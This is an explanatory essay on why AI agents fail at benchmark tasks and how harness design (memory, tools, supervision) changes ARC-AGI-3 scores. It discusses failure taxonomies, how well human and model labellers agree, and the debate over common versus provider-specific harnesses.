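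Some of Wang and colleagues' examples show how hard it can be to assign a failure to one cause. In one web task, the agent has to report the total of its latest cancelled order. It finds the order, reads the total of $365.42, and writes that it will report the answer after visiting the Video Games page. It keeps leaving the orders page like this until it reaches the limit of 60 steps. Wang and colleagues use this run to illustrate history error accumulation, though planning error would fit just as well. In another excerpt, with the same order and detour, the agent goes back to look up the total again, and they attribute this to the agent no longer retaining it.

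### How well the labels agree

Two experts independently labelled the same 40 failed runs. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa, was 0.61. Kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If chance alone would produce agreement on 30% of runs, for example, a kappa of 0.61 means that the experts agreed on about 73%. They would then have disagreed on more than a quarter of the runs.

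A language model labelled the full set. Its agreement with one human expert on 40 runs was 0.84, higher than the agreement between the two humans. The model can therefore reproduce one person's way of labelling, but both could still be wrong about the true cause.

Planning error was the most common label in every domain:

| Domain | Success rate | Planning errors, share of failures | Next most common label |
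|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 24.1% | 74.9% | Environment, 11.3% |
| Operating systems | 40.3% | 36.7% | Instruction, 25.9% |
| Databases | 36.9% | 79.3% | False assumption, 7.5% |
| Robot arms | 42.2% | 94.9% | – |

The figure for robot arms reflects the setup more than the models. The agent had to write its whole plan before the arms moved, so it got no feedback along the way and could hardly fail at anything except planning. The planning label is also broad enough to cover a bad strategy, steps in the wrong order, and even a single command with a syntax error.

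GPT-5 mini and Claude 4 Sonnet failed in different ways on operating-system tasks, so a developer would want to fix different things in each. Memory limitations accounted for 24.6% of GPT-5 mini's failures, while Claude 4 Sonnet's most common problems were with the environment (44.3%) and instructions (23.4%).

Wang and colleagues conclude that planning errors and catastrophic forgetting are the dominant bottlenecks. Their figures support this for planning errors but not for forgetting. In their breakdown by model, forgetting and false assumptions together made up only about 2.5% of GPT-5 mini's failures and 4.4% of Claude 4 Sonnet's. They also state that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer, but they report failures by domain and model, not by task length.

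History error accumulation accounted for 0.1% of failures on operating systems, about one run, and none elsewhere. These figures don't show that errors rarely compound. In the paper's worked examples, the label describes the immediate cause at the point where the run first went irreversibly wrong. If the judge worked the same way, it would have labeled the original mistake and ignored the later errors it caused.

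Labelling errors can also lead researchers to blame the model for a problem in the harness. When OpenAI staff looked at GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 games, the model at first "didn't appear too bright". It dwelled on each action and made little progress. Its score tripled once they changed the harness's memory settings. A careful reader could have labelled those games as planning errors or false assumptions, which would have described the agent's behavior accurately without identifying what needed fixing.

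### Does the score belong to the model or to the whole system?

NVIDIA (2026) reported an even larger effect with Agentic Variation Operators (AVO), a general-purpose coding agent that it first used to speed up programs for graphics chips. AVO gives the model persistent memory, tools, and a supervisor that can intervene when progress stalls. With AVO, Claude Opus 5 completed all 183 levels of the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games and scored 100%. NVIDIA's baseline for the model was 30%, which matches the 30.2% from ARC Prize's own test.

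NVIDIA takes the result as evidence that system design can make this level of performance possible. The general claim is plausible, since Schema had already brought other models to about 99% on the same games without changing their weights. But the 70-point difference doesn't cleanly measure what AVO adds, because ARC Prize tested Opus 5 on its semi-private games, while AVO played the public ones, which any developer can study in advance. The right baseline would be Opus 5 on the public games in an ordinary harness. AVO also changed the memory, the tools and the supervision all at once, so the joint result doesn't show how much each contributed, as in the made-up attribution example.

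After OpenAI published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses built to solve ARC-AGI-3 or containing knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He allowed general settings that a company offers to all its users, provided that the company didn't develop them for the benchmark. Chollet conceded that this creates "a potential parity issue" when companies offer different settings, but found it acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

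AVO doesn't fit clearly into either category. NVIDIA built the agent for other work and didn't change it for ARC-AGI-3, but connected it to the games with tools made for that purpose. AVO is also much more than a setting a user can switch on.

### The case for a common harness and the case for each model's own

The main argument for a common harness is that if engineers write their own strategy into a harness, a high score may reflect their understanding of the game rather than the model's. For example, The Decoder reports that in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness was designed for and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

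ARC Prize adds that its Standard harness gives the model all the information it needs to solve each game, and that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to succeed under those conditions. If a model can't select which notes to keep without help, that is arguably a real weakness that the test should reveal.

Extra tools also complicate the comparison with people. In a more advanced harness called PRO-LONG, GPT-6 Astra could run code, and for one maze game it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and predicting patrol movements. The human participants had no code interpreter or scratch pad. ARC Prize therefore treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

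OpenAI argues that each model should be tested with its own settings, because retained reasoning and compaction match how its models were trained and how people use them. A test that turns these features off measures the model under conditions few users will encounter.

A shared harness may not be neutral either. According to The Decoder, the dispute centers on whether ARC Prize tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's interface already offered. If so, the shared harness favored one company's models.

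Both arguments are sound because they concern different questions. A common harness is better for showing which model performs best with minimal help, while a developer choosing a model for a product needs to know how each model performs with the features that come with it. ARC Prize now treats these as separate questions in its testing policy and labels each ARC-AGI-3 score with the harness used.

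Both kinds of score give only a lower bound on a model's ability. A low score shows that one combination of model and harness failed, but the same model may succeed with a better harness. Treating GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% as a measure of how well it could learn a new game would have badly underestimated it.

Testers can't correct for a weak harness by adding a fixed number of points, because the effect varies too much between models. Faisal reports that moving from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter added 30 points to GPT-6.2 Astra's score and 48 to Gemini 4 Argon's. Astra's score rose to 100%, so its 30-point gain may understate how much the change helped.
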